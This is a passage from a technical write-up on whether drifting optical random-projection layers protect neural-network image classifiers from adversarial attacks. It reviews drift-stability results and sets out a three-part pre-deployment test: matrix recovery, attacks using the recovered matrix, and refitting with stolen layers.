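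Two other optical systems stayed stable for at least ten hours. In *Programming Nonlinear Propagation for Efficient Optical Learning Machines*, a fibre-based classifier averaged 83.8% accuracy over 15 hours, with a standard deviation of 0.35%. *Annealing-inspired training of an optical neural network with ternary weights* (2024) reports a nearly constant error over ten hours without retraining. White paint may be less stable. *Statistical physics of linear and bilinear inference problems* (2016) describes a layer whose matrix varied only weakly over several minutes.

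Drift that takes even several minutes is much too slow to stop an attacker, who needs 16 seconds at 512 inputs. The owner needs the classifier to keep working for hours or days. Drift fast enough to spoil the attack would force the owner to refit every few seconds, so drift offers no useful protection to a small layer.

An attacker can also correct for some kinds of drift. In *Optical transmission matrix measurement sampled on a dense hexagonal lattice* (2019), the phase drifted by about one radian during an 11-minute measurement with a reference beam. The researchers reduced the error to 0.07 radians using reference images taken after every 20 input positions. This drift shifted the phase of the whole image together, which is easier to correct than changes in the scattering material itself.

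The owner's recalibration also has limits. *Efficient training of a 128-modes 3D continuously coupled photonic chip* (2026) describes adjusting a chip's settings after several days of drift, but says this may not compensate for large changes. *Training Hybrid Neural Networks with Multimode Optical Nonlinearities Using Digital Twins* (2025) tested faster drift by turning a mechanical actuator a little further at the start of every training pass. Continued training during the drift improved the final accuracy by up to 39%.

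The owner can detect drift by regularly running a fixed set of labelled images and a few fixed bit patterns. If accuracy falls while the readings from the bit patterns change slowly, drift is the likely cause. A sudden change in the readings could mean someone has moved the optics or changed the wavelength.

### Testing the layer before deployment

The owner should test the physical device at the size they plan to use, because results from a smaller or simulated layer may not carry over. A basic test has three parts:

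1. Recover the matrix. Give the testers device access, and let them use both numerical interferometry and phase retrieval from random patterns. Check the recovered matrix on patterns they didn't use to calculate it.
2. Attack with the recovered matrix. Calculate both the fields and the gradients from it, and increase the number of attack steps until the results stop improving. Then change the real matrix, refit the classifier and try the same adversarial examples again.
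3. Refit with a fresh matrix. Give the testers the stolen digital layers and a small share of the training data, such as 1% or 10%, but no access to the device. Let them add their own random matrix and train a new final layer.

Each part needs two comparisons. The first is with an undefended network that has the same convolutional layers and an ordinary classifier. The owner should retrain that classifier on the same images, because retraining alone made networks more resistant to one attack in the ROPUST tests by Cappelli and colleagues. The second is with the same defended network, but using a simulated random layer whose matrix the testers know.

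| Test | Physical layer | Simulated random layer | Undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover the matrix | Exposures, total time and prediction error | The same, plus the error in the entries after aligning the rows | No recovery needed, because the weights are in the files |
| Attack | Accuracy using the recovered matrix | Accuracy using the true matrix | Accuracy using exact gradients |
| Refit | Accuracy of the copy and agreement with the original | The same, with the true matrix withheld | Accuracy of the stolen network without retraining |

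If the physical layer resists the attack no better than the simulated layer with a known matrix, keeping its parameters secret gives no protection against an attacker with device access. The refitting test measures how much extra work secrecy creates for a thief who has only the files. If the copy is almost as accurate as the original, that work is little more than getting the data and training a final layer.
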